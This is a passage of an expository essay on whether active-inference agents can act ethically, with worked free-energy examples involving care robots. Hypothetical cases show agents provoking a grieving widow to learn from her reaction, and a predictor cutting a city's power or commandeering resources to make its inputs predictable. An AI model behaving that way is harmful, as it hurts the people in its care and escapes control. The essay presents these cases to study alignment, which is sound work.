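# Ethical action selection in active-inference agents, and where their knowledge of harm comes from

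## Predictive processing, active inference and the problem of harm

Active inference is a theory of perception and action in which an agent, living or artificial, uses a probabilistic model of its surroundings to predict what it will sense, and chooses actions that it predicts will bring about the outcomes it prefers. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed it from his free energy principle, a mathematical account of how living things stay within the range of conditions they can survive. Engineers and roboticists now build agents with it, philosophers debate what it implies about belief and desire, and a few researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue) see it as the beginnings of a general theory of agency.

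Several authors now propose that such an agent could choose ethically, though so far their proposals consist mostly of theory and small simulations. *Normative active inference* (2025) considers an agent on the road that must decide whether to cross a solid line to let an emergency vehicle pass, and supports its account of legal norms with a simulation study. *NAEL* (2025), short for Non-Anthropocentric Ethical Logic, combines active inference with symbolic logic and treats ethical reasoning as minimising global uncertainty. Related work is on a similar scale. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, study agency in a maze with three actions and four possible observations.

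### Predicting, and acting on the prediction

Predictive processing is the broader idea behind the theory. It holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals, rather than building a picture of the world from raw input. What travels up from the senses is mainly the prediction error, the difference between the predicted signal and the one that arrived. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) describes a hierarchy in which higher brain areas hold hypotheses about the activity of lower ones, and errors revise those hypotheses. For example, someone walking down a dark staircase may reach for one step too many. Their foot meets the floor earlier than predicted, and their estimate of where the stairs end changes at once.

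How much the estimate changes depends on precision, the inverse of uncertainty, which weights the error. A driver in thick fog relies more on memory of the road than on a vague grey shape ahead, but would trust sight over memory on a clear morning. Yon and colleagues call a hypothesis "stubborn" when the agent gives its own predictions high precision and the incoming evidence low precision. Preferences and candidate actions can also have precisions, which is important for moral choices.

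Active inference adds action as a second way to remove a prediction error. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, explains this with a cup of tea in Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Suppose Kulveit's brain predicts that he will be holding a cup in a few seconds, but his hand is empty. He can remove the error by dropping the prediction or by picking up the cup. Active inference claims that the same equations describe both. Kulveit thinks neuroscientists now find the account of perception fairly uncontroversial, but its extension to action more controversial.

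Something has to stop the agent from always revising its prediction instead of acting. According to Kulveit, the original literature uses a "fixed prior" for this. Evolution fixed the body's prediction of its own temperature, so a person who gets cold can't revise the prediction downwards, and the error persists until they do something, such as putting on a sweater. Kulveit says that without some such addition, the system would by default try to make its environment more predictable, exploring a bit to find out where its inputs come from. That is already awkward for anyone hoping to derive ethics from prediction alone, since many predictable environments are terrible to live in.

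### The parts of the model

*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the basic terms of active inference with a heat source. The sensation of warmth is an observation. The temperature of the source is a hidden state, which the agent never senses directly and has to infer. The generative model is the agent's probabilistic model of how hidden states change and how they produce observations. A policy is a candidate action or sequence of actions the agent evaluates before acting, such as "step closer, then hold out a hand".

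Surprise, in this literature, is a number. It is the negative log probability of an observation under the generative model, −ln p(o), so improbable observations have high surprise whether or not anyone feels startled. Computing it exactly means adding up every hidden state that could have produced the observation, which is often intractable. Agents therefore work with variational free energy, which depends on the agent's current belief about the hidden states, q(s):

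F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)] = −ln p(o) + KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)]

The first term on the right is the surprise. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's belief departs from the one Bayes' rule would give. This divergence is never negative, so free energy F is an upper bound on surprise.

Suppose a kitchen has a fire 1% of the time, and its smoke alarm sounds in 95% of fires and 5% of the time when there is no fire, because of burnt toast or something similar. The probability of hearing the alarm is then 0.059, and its surprise is about 2.83. By Bayes' rule, the alarm raises the probability of fire from 1% to about 16%. An agent that hears the alarm but still believes the probability is 1% has a free energy of about 2.97. Updating to 16% lowers it to 2.83. Reinterpreting the alarm cannot lower it further under that model, but the agent can act to change its next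 observation.

Simulations of active inference commonly use discrete time and a finite list of states and observations. The model then reduces to a few arrays of numbers, each with a standard letter. *pymdp* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2022), a free software library for building active-inference agents, uses the same letters.

| Part | What it holds | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| A, the likelihood | The probability of each observation in each hidden state | The alarm sounds in 95% of fires and 5% of the time otherwise |
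| B, the transitions | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | A fire blanket will probably put the fire out; waiting probably won't |
| C, the prior preferences, also written P̃(o) | How strongly the agent prefers each observation | Silence ranks above the alarm |
| D, the initial beliefs | The probability of each hidden state before any observation | There is a 1% chance of fire |

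In a toy simulation the designer may well type in all four, but an agent can learn A, B and D from experience, and the usual method amounts to counting. Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024) give the rule in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*. When the agent makes an observation, it increases the count linking that observation to each hidden state by the probability it assigns to having been in that state. After enough alarms set off by burnt toast, the agent's A array will contain a good estimate of how often the alarm is false. The agent cannot learn from these counts that burning down is bad.

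An agent's preference for avoiding harm has to come from C, its preference distribution, which the designer usually sets by hand. The learning routines that Heins and colleagues name update A, B and D, but not C, and van Oostrum and colleagues assume that someone has given the agent its preferences. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) states that the designer needs to specify the preferences in advance because active-inference agents in general can't learn what they should do. It adds that researchers have given hardly any attention to how to specify them. Some work does try to have agents learn their preferences. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021), for example, proposes a method for learning them from experts. Other engineers tell the agent to prefer an existing reward signal, but a designer still has to choose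 that signal.

If an active-inference agent avoids an outcome because it is harmful, the first things to check are C, which encodes the agent's prior preferences over outcomes, and who specified it.

### Two senses of "expect"

Active inference represents both predictions and preferences as probabilities, which makes them easy to confuse. In everyday speech, "expect" can also refer to either, but people don't confuse the two. A nurse who expects several people with head injuries on a Saturday night shift is making a forecast, while a teacher who walks into a noisy classroom and says she expects silence is stating what she wants.

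Da Costa and colleagues describe a preference as an "optimism bias" in the agent's model. The model scores preferred sensations as more likely, which makes the actions that lead to them more plausible. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)*, a review, uses the phrase "expect (hope)" when it introduces an agent's goals. In *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024) warn that "surprise" has an idiosyncratic sense here, meaning both unexpected and undesirable, and give the example of a person whose body temperature has dropped to 35°C. *Learned uncertainty*, which is about anxiety, calls a surprising state aversive by definition.

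That last claim is fine if "surprising" means improbable under the agent's preferences, but false if it means improbable under the agent's forecasts. A lottery winner is delighted by something they didn't expect, and someone in the tenth year of chronic pain wakes up to the pain they forecast.

The smoke alarm is another example of this. If it is moved to a building where there is a fire half the time, it sounds with probability 0.5. The surprise of hearing it drops from 2.83 to 0.69 because the new building is more dangerous, and the probability that an alarm means fire rises from 16% to 95%.

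Minimising surprise leads an active-inference agent to avoid causing injuries only if somebody has already made injuries unlikely under its preferences, C. The moral content then comes from C, and minimising surprise is just the means of acting on it. Moral claims about these agents often confuse this sense of surprise with another, in which an event is surprising if the agent's forecasts make it unlikely. Injuries are not surprising in that sense wherever they are routine, so a slaughterhouse or a war would satisfy the agent once it had a good model of them. The proposal in *NAEL* to treat ethical reasoning as minimising global uncertainty faces the same difficulty, because people can be entirely certain of something awful. The judgement that it is awful would have to come from elsewhere in the framework, perhaps from its symbolic rules.

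Researchers disagree about whether the human brain keeps predictions and desires separate. Some defenders of predictive processing hold a "desert landscape" view of the mind, in which desires are just predictions. Yon and colleagues object that a single state can't represent both that a person's hand is at their side and that they would like it to be around a mug. The standard reply is that the brain gives the "hand around the mug" prediction high precision, so that it drives movement. But raising that precision means lowering the precision of the evidence that could correct the prediction, and people do monitor and correct their reaches as they make them. Yon and colleagues also point to addiction, where a person can expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel a strong compulsion to take it.

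By contrast, *Born to act* (Krupnik, 2025) argues that the split between belief and desire is unnecessary and that desire is itself a layered kind of inference. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) start from the idea that the brain prioritizes certain predictions, which they call "first priors".

We can analyse an engineered agent without settling the philosophical question about brains. In a discrete model, the agent's forecast comes from A, B, D and its current beliefs, while its preferences are in C, so an observer can read the two separately. Wilson and colleagues rely on this separation when they describe the agent's beliefs about hidden states as belief-like and its preferences over observations as desire-like.

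### Making harm count

Specifying C well is not enough, because C can rank only what the agent can observe. A harm signal is any input to the agent that varies with whether someone suffers harm, such as a cry, a falling pulse on a monitor, or a message reading "that hurt". A signal can be weak or misleading and still qualify. A smoke alarm is a poor harm signal because toast can also set it off, and an agent that prefers only silence could satisfy that preference by removing the battery.

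A learned harm representation is an internal variable or model, acquired from data, that tracks whether an outcome or action is harmful. A classifier trained on thousands of human judgements about described actions would be an example, if it tracks harm and not just the wording of the descriptions. An agent could have either a harm representation or a harm signal without the other. For example, it could have learned about burns from text but be unable to observe when someone is burned, or it could hear a scream but treat it only as another sound to predict.

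Wilson and colleagues simulate an agent in a maze small enough to check all of this by hand. One arm, chosen at random, contains cheese and the other an electric shock, and the agent cannot leave the first arm it enters. A cue in a third location shows which arm has the cheese. The designers gave the agent a preference for cheese and an aversion to shocks. It goes first to the cue, which provides exactly one bit of information, and then to the cheese.

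Without its preferences, the agent would still have a reason to visit the cue, which provides one bit of information. It would then know exactly where the shock is but have no reason to avoid it. If the agent kept its original preferences but its walk to the cheese shocked a second animal in the next room, it would evaluate its options the same way whether or not that animal suffered, because none of its four observations (cheese, shock, left, right) varies with what happens to the animal. Neither more exploration of the same maze nor better inference would help.

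An active-inference agent chooses among policies by scoring each one. The score, called expected free energy, combines the mismatch between predicted and preferred outcomes with uncertainty. An agent can model the world accurately and encounter little surprise yet still have bad aims and cause harm. So the question for any proposal that such an agent could act ethically is what, if anything, makes harm to someone else change the score.

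## How expected free energy scores an action

The score that an active-inference agent gives to a policy π has two parts:

G(π) = KL[Q(o|π) ‖ P̃(o)] + E[H(P(o|s))]

The first part, risk, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q(o|π), the agent's forecast of what it will observe if it follows the policy, and P̃(o), its preference distribution. It measures how far the forecast is from the preferences. The second part, ambiguity, is how unsure the agent would be about its next observation even if it knew the hidden state. This uncertainty is measured by the entropy H, the average surprise of a distribution, and E averages it over the states the agent predicts under the policy. Lower scores are better.

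### Another way to write the score

Writing out the divergence gives risk as −H(Q(o|π)) − E[ln P̃(o)]. Substituting this into the score gives:

G(π) = −E[ln P̃(o)] − (H(Q(o|π)) − E[H(P(o|s))])

The bracket is the agent's uncertainty about its next observation, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the state. This difference equals the expected information gain, which is how far, on average, the observation will move the agent's beliefs about the state. Minimising risk plus ambiguity is therefore the same as maximising expected log preference plus expected information gain. Van Oostrum and colleagues prove the equality using Bayes' rule.

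*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) points out that information gain has two parts, one in the risk term and the other in the ambiguity term. The name "risk" is slightly misleading because the part in the risk term is a bonus for policies whose outcomes are hard to predict.

Ambiguity can matter morally too. Suppose a robot in a care home has time to visit one of two residents, and gives each a 50% chance of being in pain. One resident's face shows pain reliably. The other has had a stroke, and she looks pained half the time whether or not she is in pain. If the robot has no preference between expressions, both visits have zero risk. Ambiguity is zero for the first resident and ln 2, or about 0.69, for the second, so the robot visits the first. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*,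 compare this tendency to the streetlight effect, where someone who has lost their keys at night looks under the lamp because they can see there. In the care home, the second resident gets less attention because her pain is hard to read.

### One decision cycle

An agent first uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the current state. For each policy, it then predicts which states will follow and what it will observe in them. It scores each policy and converts the scores into probabilities, giving lower scores higher probabilities. In the version that van Oostrum and colleagues describe, the agent samples a policy from these probabilities, carries out only its first action and discards the rest. The cycle repeats with the next observation.

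Their worked example is a maze like the one Wilson and colleagues use, with a reward and a loss in place of the cheese and the shock. The agent plans two moves ahead, which gives it 16 policies. It moves first to the cue with probability of about 0.30, and to each arm with probability of about 0.27. Once the cue has shown that the reward is on the right, the agent goes right with probability 0.52, but still goes left, towards a loss it now fully expects, with probability 0.08. The policy precision γ controls how strongly an agent favours policies with lower expected free energy, but the examples below take the policy with the lowest expected free energy.

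### A robot decides whether to lift

Suppose the care robot has to move a resident from her bed to a chair. It can lift her now, or ask first whether anything hurts. The three possible outcomes are that she gets the help she needs, the help comes late, or the robot hurts her. The robot observes the outcome directly, so ambiguity is zero and the score equals the risk. Each outcome contributes its forecast probability multiplied by the natural log of the ratio of that probability to its preferred probability.

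| Outcome | Preference | Forecast, lift now | Contribution | Forecast, ask first | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.70 | −0.176 |
| Delayed | 0.099 | 0 | 0 | 0.299 | 0.330 |
| Hurt | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.196 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Score (from unrounded values) | | | 0.247 | | 0.155 |

The robot asks. Most of the penalty for lifting comes from the chance of hurting her, which is fifty times the preferred probability.

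Now suppose the designer had entered 0.01 for "hurt" and reduced "delayed" to 0.09 so that the preferences still add up to 1. Lifting then scores 0.132 and asking 0.181, so the robot lifts. It still believes it has a 5% chance of hurting the resident, and its choice changes only because the designer set different preferences.

The switch happens when the preference for "hurt" reaches about 0.005. Both 0.001 and 0.01 look like reasonable ways to express that injuries are much worse than delays, and it is hard to see how a designer would know which side of 0.005 to choose. The robot's beliefs also matter, but with the original preferences, its estimate of the injury risk would have to fall from 5% to below about 2.4% to cause the same switch.

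*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) notes that the standard score evaluates fixed sequences of actions, so it can't by itself represent later actions that depend on later observations. The robot therefore can't score "ask, then lift only if she says it's fine". Instead, the designer has to account for the whole conversation in the three forecast numbers for "ask first".

### Comparison with expected utility

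An expected-utility agent weights each outcome's utility by its probability and chooses the action with the highest total. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) explains that if the utilities are log preferences, this is the same as scoring actions by expected free energy without the information gain. With the original preferences, lifting has an expected log preference of −0.445 and asking has −0.772, so the utility agent lifts, whereas the active-inference robot with the same preferences asked.

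The difference comes from information gain, which is 0.199 for lifting and 0.618 for asking. When outcomes are fully observed, information gain is just the entropy of the forecast. The outcome of asking is harder to predict, because it could be either help or a delay, so asking scores better on this term. The robot is not asking in order to find out about the resident's sore shoulder, because the model includes neither the shoulder nor the resident's answer.

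A third option that was certain to help would score −ln 0.90, or 0.105, which beats both lifting and asking. But a fourth option that helps 90% of the time, causes delays 9.9% of the time and injures a resident 0.1% of the time would score exactly 0, so the robot would choose it over the option that always helps. This happens because risk is lowest when outcomes occur at their preferred frequencies. Someone who gives help 900 times the weight of an injury presumably doesn't want one injury per thousand lifts. A utility agent would never choose the fourth option over the third, because replacing some of the good outcomes with worse ones always lowers the average utility.

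Sharper preferences reduce the problem. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* considers the limit in which preferences become infinitely sharp. If the agent also knows how its actions change the world and its inference is exact, standard active inference maximises reward one step ahead, but not further. A recursive version called sophisticated active inference does so over any finite horizon. With infinitely sharp preferences, however, the care robot would lift, because the bonus that made it ask no longer affects its choice. A designer who specifies utilities and wants the robot to ask would have to set the utility of an injury below about −13.6, compared with −6.9 in the example.

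Utility agents can also seek information. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) points out that the Bayes-optimal policy for maximising expected reward already trades off exploration and exploitation, because it accounts for how the agent's beliefs will change. Such an agent would ask about the shoulder if the answer might improve how it lifts by enough to justify the delay. Expected free energy approximates this behaviour by rewarding information directly, so it gives information the same credit whether or not the agent will ever use it.

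### Caution about large losses

Da Costa and colleagues argue that expected free energy makes agents risk-averse, meaning they avoid choices that could lead to a large loss even when the expected payoff is neutral. They recommend this for applications such as robot-assisted surgery and algorithmic trading, where mistakes can be catastrophic.

Their evidence is a simulation of a similar maze, except that an agent can leave an arm after entering it. One arm pays $1,000 for each time step an agent spends there and the other costs it $1,000. Each agent starts in the middle and makes two moves.

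- The active-inference agent goes to the cue and then to the reward, so it always ends up with $1,000.
- The reward-maximising agent sees an expected payoff of $0 everywhere on its first move, so it moves at random and may waste the move by staying in the middle.
- An agent that maximises reward plus information gain leaves the middle, but is indifferent between the cue and the arms. It ends up with $2,000, $1,000 or nothing, with equal probability.

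The reward maximiser in this comparison is a weak baseline because it scores only the immediate payoff of its first move. An agent that planned both moves would account for the $1,000 it could collect after leaving the middle.

It is also unclear whether the active-inference agent's caution follows from the formula. Da Costa and colleagues set log preferences in proportion to dollars, with 1,000 for the reward, −1,000 for the loss and 0 elsewhere. On the first move, an arm's expected log preference is therefore 0, the same as the cue's. The agent is equally uncertain about the reward's location when it makes either move. Ambiguity is zero in both places because the state determines the observation. Working through the formula by hand thus gives the cue and the arms equal scores. To prefer the cue, the agent needs preferences that put the loss further below neutral than the reward is above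 it.

Da Costa and colleagues show that the reward agents also go to the cue if the middle costs $1 and the loss is $1,001 instead of $1,000. They object that tuning rewards by hand is impractical in complex environments, since nobody can say whether the loss should be −1,001 or −1,005. The objection is fair, but the designer of the care robot had the same trouble choosing between 0.001 and 0.01.

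Log preferences are asymmetric. A probability can't exceed 1, so its log can't exceed 0, but the log falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. A designer can therefore make an outcome as bad as they like. If they set the preference for "hurt" to exactly zero, any policy with any chance of an injury gets an infinite score. The care robot couldn't then choose between lifting and asking, because even asking carries a 0.1% chance of hurting her, so both would score infinity.

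*What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019), which is more critical, also describes active inference as risk-sensitive when observations are rewards that vary by chance, because it favours actions that make outcomes less variable. Not every version of the score favours such actions. The care robot chose the more variable option, and whether that was cautious depends on what the possible outcomes were.

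The caution that Da Costa and colleagues describe applies to any unpreferred outcome, so it isn't yet moral caution. If "hurt" meant that the robot had scratched its own casing, every number in the example would stay the same, and the robot would avoid scratches as carefully as it had avoided hurting the resident. A trading agent that avoids large losses protects the firm's money, and if customers' losses aren't among its outcomes, it may do so at their expense.

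### Competing definitions

So far the preferences have been over observations. Many authors put them over hidden states instead:

G(π) = KL[Q(s|π) ‖ P̃(s)] + E[H(P(o|s))]

Ambiguity is unchanged, but risk now compares the states the agent predicts with the states it prefers. Da Costa and colleagues use this version, as does *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025). *EcoNet* (2025), which uses active inference to manage household energy, instead defines preferences over observations.

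The literature has no single agreed definition of expected free energy. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues examine four formulations and ask whether one definition can yield them all. Defining it as risk over observations plus ambiguity yields all four, provided that the preferred distribution links states to observations in the same way as the agent's model. They find this definition intuitively appealing but find no rigorous justification for it. Risk over states plus ambiguity can be derived by assuming that the agent reaches its preferred states, but it yields only two of the four formulations.

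Under the same condition, the state score is never lower than the observation score. The gap is the average divergence between the agent's belief about the state after an observation and the belief that the preferred distribution would imply from that observation. The gap disappears when observations reveal the state exactly, which is why the care-robot example gives the same numbers under both definitions.

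In other cases the choice can matter a lot. Suppose that lifting a resident hurts her 5% of the time, and that she has dementia and cries out only one time in ten when something hurts. The robot's beliefs about injury are the same whichever way the designer sets the preferences. But lifting has a risk of 0.004 if the preferences are over observations, at one cry per thousand lifts, and 0.148 if they are over states, at one injury per thousand lifts.

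This example favours preferences over states, which Champion and colleagues also consider mathematically safer. But the designer has to know which states the agent should prefer. If a neural network has learned the states from data, they may be entangled and hard to interpret, and there may be no single state that means "hurt". Champion and colleagues suggest that preferences over observations will often be more practical.

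Observation preferences can also be incompatible with any preferences over states. Champion and colleagues give an example with two states and two observations, where each state produces its matching observation 60% of the time. Suppose a sensor reads either "comfortable" or "uncomfortable", and the designer gives "comfortable" a preferred probability of 0.8. The sensor would read "comfortable" only 60% of the time even if the resident were always comfortable. Solving for the state preferences that would produce 0.8 gives 2 and −1, which aren't valid probabilities.

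Either kind of agent can still work on its own, but difficulties arise from using both kinds of preference together or applying a result from one definition to the other. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) likewise cautions against treating the two forms as automatically interchangeable. An argument that an agent avoids harm under one definition therefore needs checking again under the other.

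### When the thing to learn is how a person reacts

Da Costa and colleagues describe information gain as a drive to answer the question "what would happen if I did that?" This drive can lead an agent to treat someone cruelly to find out how they will react, though it is harmless when the agent only wants to know what is in a cupboard.

Suppose a companion robot doesn't know whether talking about her husband upsets a widow, and thinks the chances are even. Its preferences are 0.75 for calm and 0.25 for distress. If it talks about the weather, she will stay calm and the robot will learn nothing, so the expected free energy is 0.288. If it mentions her husband, the 50% chance of distress lowers the expected log preference from −0.288 to −0.837. But her reaction will also show whether the topic upsets her, an information gain of 0.693. Mentioning him has the lower expected free energy, 0.837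 − 0.693 = 0.144, so the robot brings him up.

A stronger preference against distress restrains the robot's curiosity. If distress has a preference of 0.1, the weather scores 0.105 and her husband 0.511, so the robot talks about the weather. Above 0.2, it would talk about her husband. But even a very strong preference doesn't remove the curiosity entirely. With distress at 0.001, the robot would still choose a remark with an estimated 0.1% chance of upsetting her over one it considers certain to be safe, because it would learn something from her reaction.

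Expected free energy gives the robot the same 0.693 for learning how she reacts to the subject, whether or not it will ever speak to her again. The usual defence of exploration is that the knowledge will be useful later. The robot might upset her once and then know to avoid the subject. A Bayes-optimal utility agent would weigh that later benefit against the risk of upsetting her, so it would have no reason to find out if it was never going to meet her again.

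Some versions of the score reward this even more. *Scaling active inference* (Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues, 2019) adds a term for information about the parameters of the agent's model. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) has a similar term, called novelty. If a robot is learning how people respond to it, those parameters could include how often a particular resident gets angry when it contradicts her, or how badly she sleeps after it wakes her up. Estimating them well takes repeated trials, so the incentive would continue after the first reaction.

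The same terms can favour gentler methods. If the robot can get a reliable answer by asking the widow directly, and the question doesn't upset her, then asking scores better than provoking her because it gives the same information without the distress. That works only if people answer informatively. If a resident says "I'm fine" whatever she feels, the robot learns nothing by asking and may learn more by provoking her. Her lack of consent wouldn't affect the score unless the designer had made consent observable to the robot and given the robot a preference for it.

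## Prior preferences and whether prediction alone makes an agent moral

How carefully the care robot treated its resident depended on a few numbers its designer had set. The philosopher William Ratoff (2021) gives a reason to think designers might not have to get such numbers right. In *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?*, he argues that any future AI with general intelligence will have a predictive-processing architecture, and that an AI with this architecture will come to value humanity as an end and avoid doing harm, whatever motivations it started with.

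Ratoff wants a safeguard that doesn't depend on everyone's cooperation. Some philosophers have proposed that we develop only AI that shares our values, but he points out that bad actors are likely to ignore this. His own argument applies to bad actors only if they have to use the same architecture. He suggests that future AI might have it because people choose it, because it is the easiest way to build general intelligence, or because it is the only way. Only the last reason would stop a determined bad actor from building something else, and companies already build very capable AI systems without this architecture.

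His claim that the architecture makes an agent moral is more interesting. In terms of prediction errors, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A predictive-processing agent learns and acts so as to reduce its prediction errors.
2. It lives among people, so much of what it has to predict is human behaviour.
3. Human behaviour has mostly been moral, or at least hasn't included taking over the world.
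4. The agent comes to predict the same behaviour from itself, and since it acts to fulfil its predictions, it behaves that way too.

An agent that predicts kindness in other people may not predict it in itself. A con artist, for example, predicts other people's kindness very well and exploits it for money. Ratoff's conclusion also requires that living among people remove any bad motivations an agent starts with.

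### Could it lose its first motivations?

Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, distinguish two theories that are both called predictive processing. In "optimistic" predictive processing, the agent predicts that it will get what it needs, such as a full stomach, and keeps that prediction until its actions make it true. In "preference" predictive processing, the agent scores policies by expected free energy and keeps its preferences separate from its forecasts. Ratoff's claim faces problems under both theories.

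Junker and colleagues discuss the philosopher Colin Klein's objection to the optimistic theory. Someone who is thirsty must keep predicting that they will drink, however long they go without water. But if they learn that the water is contaminated, they need to drop the prediction. They could use a list of exceptions to decide when to drop it, but even for a simple creature the list would be practically endless.

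Suppose an AI starts out with a firm prediction that its owner will be rich, and acts to make this true by defrauding people. It is hard to see how this prediction could survive the owner's bad years but fade after a few years among honest people. The strength of a prediction could vary with context, as it does for the philosopher Andy Clark, who treats desires as predictions with different precisions and time scales. But Ratoff would then need to explain why living among people weakens the bad predictions and not the good ones.

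Under the preference theory, the two things simply come apart. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue. It learns to forecast blue and goes on preferring red, because the rules that update its beliefs don't touch its preferences. An agent that preferred to see people miserable could likewise spend years in a friendly town, forecast the friendliness perfectly, and still prefer misery. (A designer could let it learn its preferences by counting what it observes, but it would then prefer whatever is common, which is only reassuring in good company.)

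Ratoff's argument works better for an agent that starts without firm motivations. Junker and colleagues describe an early simulation by Friston and others in which the agent first watched the correct sequence of actions, unable to intervene. Once it could act, it made its observations match the sequence it had learned. So an agent can learn a goal by prediction alone, but here the researchers chose what it saw.

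### An agent that only predicts people

An AI whose only aim is to predict what a person would do in its situation, and then do that, would be unlikely to take over the world. Even if it worked out how, it would give that action a very low probability because people hardly ever do it.

Such an AI would also be of little use. People want superintelligence to do what humans can't, such as cure a disease that nobody has managed to cure. A human researcher's most probable next step is to run another experiment that fails. Anyone who wanted the cure would have a strong reason to give the AI a goal of its own, and the argument for its safety would then no longer apply.

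Even the pure predictor is safe only if it copies a fixed record of human behaviour, which it can't match any better by changing the world. An agent that acts to keep its future prediction errors low can do so by making the world easier to predict. If it had to forecast a city's electricity use, for example, it could make its forecasts perfectly accurate by cutting the power. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, raises a similar possibility for a powerful model that predicts the next piece of text and can take its own earlier outputs into account. In theory, the model could learn to commandeer resources so that it received only inputs that were easy to predict.

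Copying a fixed record is no better than the behaviour in the record. Suppose an AI learns from prison guards who beat 30% of the prisoners who complain. If it picks its actions at random according to their forecast probabilities, it will also beat 30% of them. If it always takes the most probable action, it will beat nobody. But if the guards beat 60%, the second method would make the AI crueller than the guards, because it would beat every prisoner who complained.

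Ratoff could reply that humanity as a whole behaves better than prison guards. That may be true, but a good predictor forecasts what people do in the situation at hand, not what they do on average. Inside the prison, it forecasts what guards do, so better prediction makes the agent behave worse.

Rarity is also a poor guide to whether an action is wrong. Takeovers are rare, but so is a guard's refusal to take part in a beating, and the predictor would avoid both. Takeovers are rare partly because hardly anyone has been in a position to attempt one. A superintelligence would be in that position, and the closest human examples are the few people who have held nearly absolute power, many of whom abused it.

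Learning from what people say rather than what they do may not help much. Kulveit suggests in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* that the part of the mind that talks and explains itself is heavily engaged in tracking social rules. An AI that learned its values from this part would mostly learn the society's norms, and it would permit cruelty to some group if those norms did.

### Desired states, priors and utilities

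A predictive-processing architecture specifies how an agent reduces errors, but not what counts as an error. The errors may be differences between the agent's sensations and its forecasts, which makes it a predictor, or between the state of the world and a desired state, which makes it work towards that state. The designer can choose any desired state. The "orthogonality thesis" in AI research holds that nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence, and predictive processing doesn't seem to be an exception. Junker and colleagues quote the philosopher David Lewis on the same idea in people: "Any values can go with any credences."

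Since log preferences can serve as utilities, a designer can also convert utilities into preferences by setting P̃(o) proportional to e^u(o). For example, a utility of 0 for a calm resident and −3 for a distressed one gives preferences of about 0.95 and 0.05. Swapping the two utilities, with no other change to the code, would give an agent that seeks the resident's distress.

People who hold that priors and utilities are interchangeable often cite the complete class theorem, a statistical result that goes back to Abraham Wald. It concerns decision rules that, for a given utility function, no alternative beats or matches in every possible state of the world. Roughly, and under certain conditions, each such rule maximises expected utility under some prior over those states, or comes arbitrarily close. So someone who sees only an agent's choices can explain them by its beliefs or by its values.

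Suppose two robots both refuse to lift a resident, when a successful lift would be worth 1. The first estimates a 5% chance of injury and counts an injury as a loss of 100. The second estimates a 50% chance and counts an injury as a loss of 10. Both have an expected loss from injury of 5, so they behave identically. Then both watch human carers perform a thousand lifts, 5% of which cause an injury. The first robot's expected loss is still 5, so it keeps refusing. The second robot's expected loss falls to 0.5, so it starts lifting.

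This limits the equivalence in an important way, because priors, unlike utilities, respond to evidence. A designer could keep the second robot's 50% estimate fixed regardless of evidence, but it would then function as a preference. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable prior exists, not that the agent contains it or that it is sensible to believe.

Converting utilities to preferences also requires the designer to choose a scale, which the utilities don't determine. Doubling every utility makes no difference to an agent that maximises expected utility, but it sharpens P̃(o), and the care robot asked first only because its preferences weren't too sharp. Doubling its original log preferences and rescaling them into probabilities makes it lift instead, with a score of 0.494 against 0.728 for asking.

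### Predicting failure and bringing it about

Kulveit describes a person whose model of the world strongly predicts failure and suffering. This person may act in ways that lead to both, because doing so keeps their prediction error low. In his model, people's motivations affect the world only through layers of beliefs, so motivations and beliefs are nearly impossible to separate. This makes it hard for an AI to infer what people value from what they do, and it might conclude that this person wants to suffer. Kulveit presents the underlying theory of the mind as a best guess and warns that he has no formal training in neuroscience.

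An AI that was certain a patient would die could reduce its prediction error by letting her die, so fulfilling one's predictions is not enough for good behaviour.

An agent that keeps its preferences in C doesn't have this fault, but pessimism can still harm it. Suppose a student prefers passing an exam to failing it, 0.9 to 0.1. If she thinks revising would raise her chance of passing from 20% to 60%, revising scores 0.31 and not revising scores 1.36, where lower is better. If she thinks it would only raise her chance from 1% to 2%, the scores are 2.16 and 2.22. With a policy precision of 1, she would revise with a probability of about 74% in the first case and 52% in the second. In the second case she still prefers to pass, but she has little reason to revise and may never find out that her forecast was wrong.

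She would seek failure only if her prior preferences (C) ranked it above success. The mathematics allows such a ranking, and *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* observes that a person can wish for pessimistic outcomes.

### The dark room

The dark-room problem is the best-known objection to building a theory of behaviour on prediction. A theory in which agents try to avoid surprise has to explain why they don't find a dark, silent room and stay there. The standard answer also matters for ethics.

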